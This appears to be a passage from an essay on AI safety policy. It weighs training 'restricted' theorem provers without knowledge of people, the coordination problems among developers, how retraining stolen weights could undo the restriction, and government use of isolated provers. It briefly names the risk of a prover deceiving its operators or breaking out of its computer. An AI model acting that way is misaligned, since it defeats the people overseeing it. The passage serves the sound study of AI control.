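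If only one company restricts its system, the danger from the others is unchanged. In Yudkowsky's account, the first three groups with AGI might refrain from making it more powerful, but the fourth would do it anyway. If, for illustration, each of ten developers had an independent 90% chance of keeping to a restriction, the chance that all ten would is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Competition could lower that chance further, because each developer that gives up the restriction gains an advantage over those that keep it.

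A restriction is also easy to reverse. A company under pressure, or a thief with a copy of the weights, could train the prover further on ordinary text, and it would learn about people while keeping much of its skill at mathematics. This should cost far less than building a comparable system from scratch, because the prover would already have the difficult abilities. A developer who releases a restricted prover for anyone to download therefore can't ensure that it stays restricted.

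Shah supports a milder policy of steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from work such as sales and marketing. Developers could follow it without removing anything from a model's training, but they would lose the additional safety of a system that never learned about people. The policy would also need some coordination, because marketing pays well.

A restricted prover has better prospects where the buyer cares more about security than about price or convenience. A government could pay for one to verify the software in its weapons or in treaty monitors, and run it on isolated computers. The checker already rejects false proofs, so the government would be paying to reduce the risk that the prover deceives its operators or breaks out of its computer. Such a customer could sustain development of restricted provers without making them competitive elsewhere, and companies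 would go on building general models for everybody else.
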